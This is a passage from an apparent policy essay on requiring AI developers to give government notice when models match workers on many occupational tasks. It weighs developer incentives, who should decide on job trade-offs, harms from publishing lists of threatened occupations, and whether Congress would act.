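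Giving notice burdens a developer far less, so competition is a weak reason against it. Notice might even attract customers, since a government-approved finding that a model matches accountants on half of their tasks would make a good advertisement. OpenAI has already used the term AGI to launch a product. Developers might then train their models to pass the test early, whether or not the training made the models more useful at work. Keeping the tasks private and using an outside evaluator would limit this, but a developer could still concentrate on the 44 occupations in the test.

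### Who should decide

It isn't obvious that a developer should limit its models to protect jobs, even if it could. Choosing to spare translators but not programmers would be a political decision made by an unelected company. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says deciding on acceptable trade-offs between risks and benefits "requires inclusive public discourse". OpenAI offers its economic proposals as a starting point for the democratic process, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says voluntary action by companies can't replace a government response that holds them all to the same standard.

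However, a developer that releases a model without considering jobs has also made a decision that affects jobs, and voters had no more say in it. A duty to notify gives the next decision to people voters can remove. In the draft, the Labor Department chooses the evaluator and writes the employment forecast, while the developer supplies data and keeps control of the model's release.

Publishing a list of threatened occupations could do harm. Students may avoid a listed profession, and employers may stop training people for it. This could cause the decline the list predicted, or a shortage if the prediction is wrong. Court reporting had an exposure score of 96% in 2023 but 21% in a 2026 re-estimate, and anyone who gave up on the profession because of the first score would have reason to be angry. The department could reduce this risk by publishing margins of error and stating prominently that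 a high score can come before growth as well as decline.

A government might also ignore the notice. An administration that objects to gloomy forecasts has little reason to welcome an official one, so the draft has developers inform the public at the same time. Serious action would need legislation, and Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judges that many of OpenAI's proposals would become politically viable only after disruption severe enough to scramble US political coalitions. Congress could avoid waiting for that disruption by passing the aid now and releasing the money only if employment later falls. But it would have to pass the aid while unemployment was 4% and most voters had not yet seen anyone lose a job to AI.
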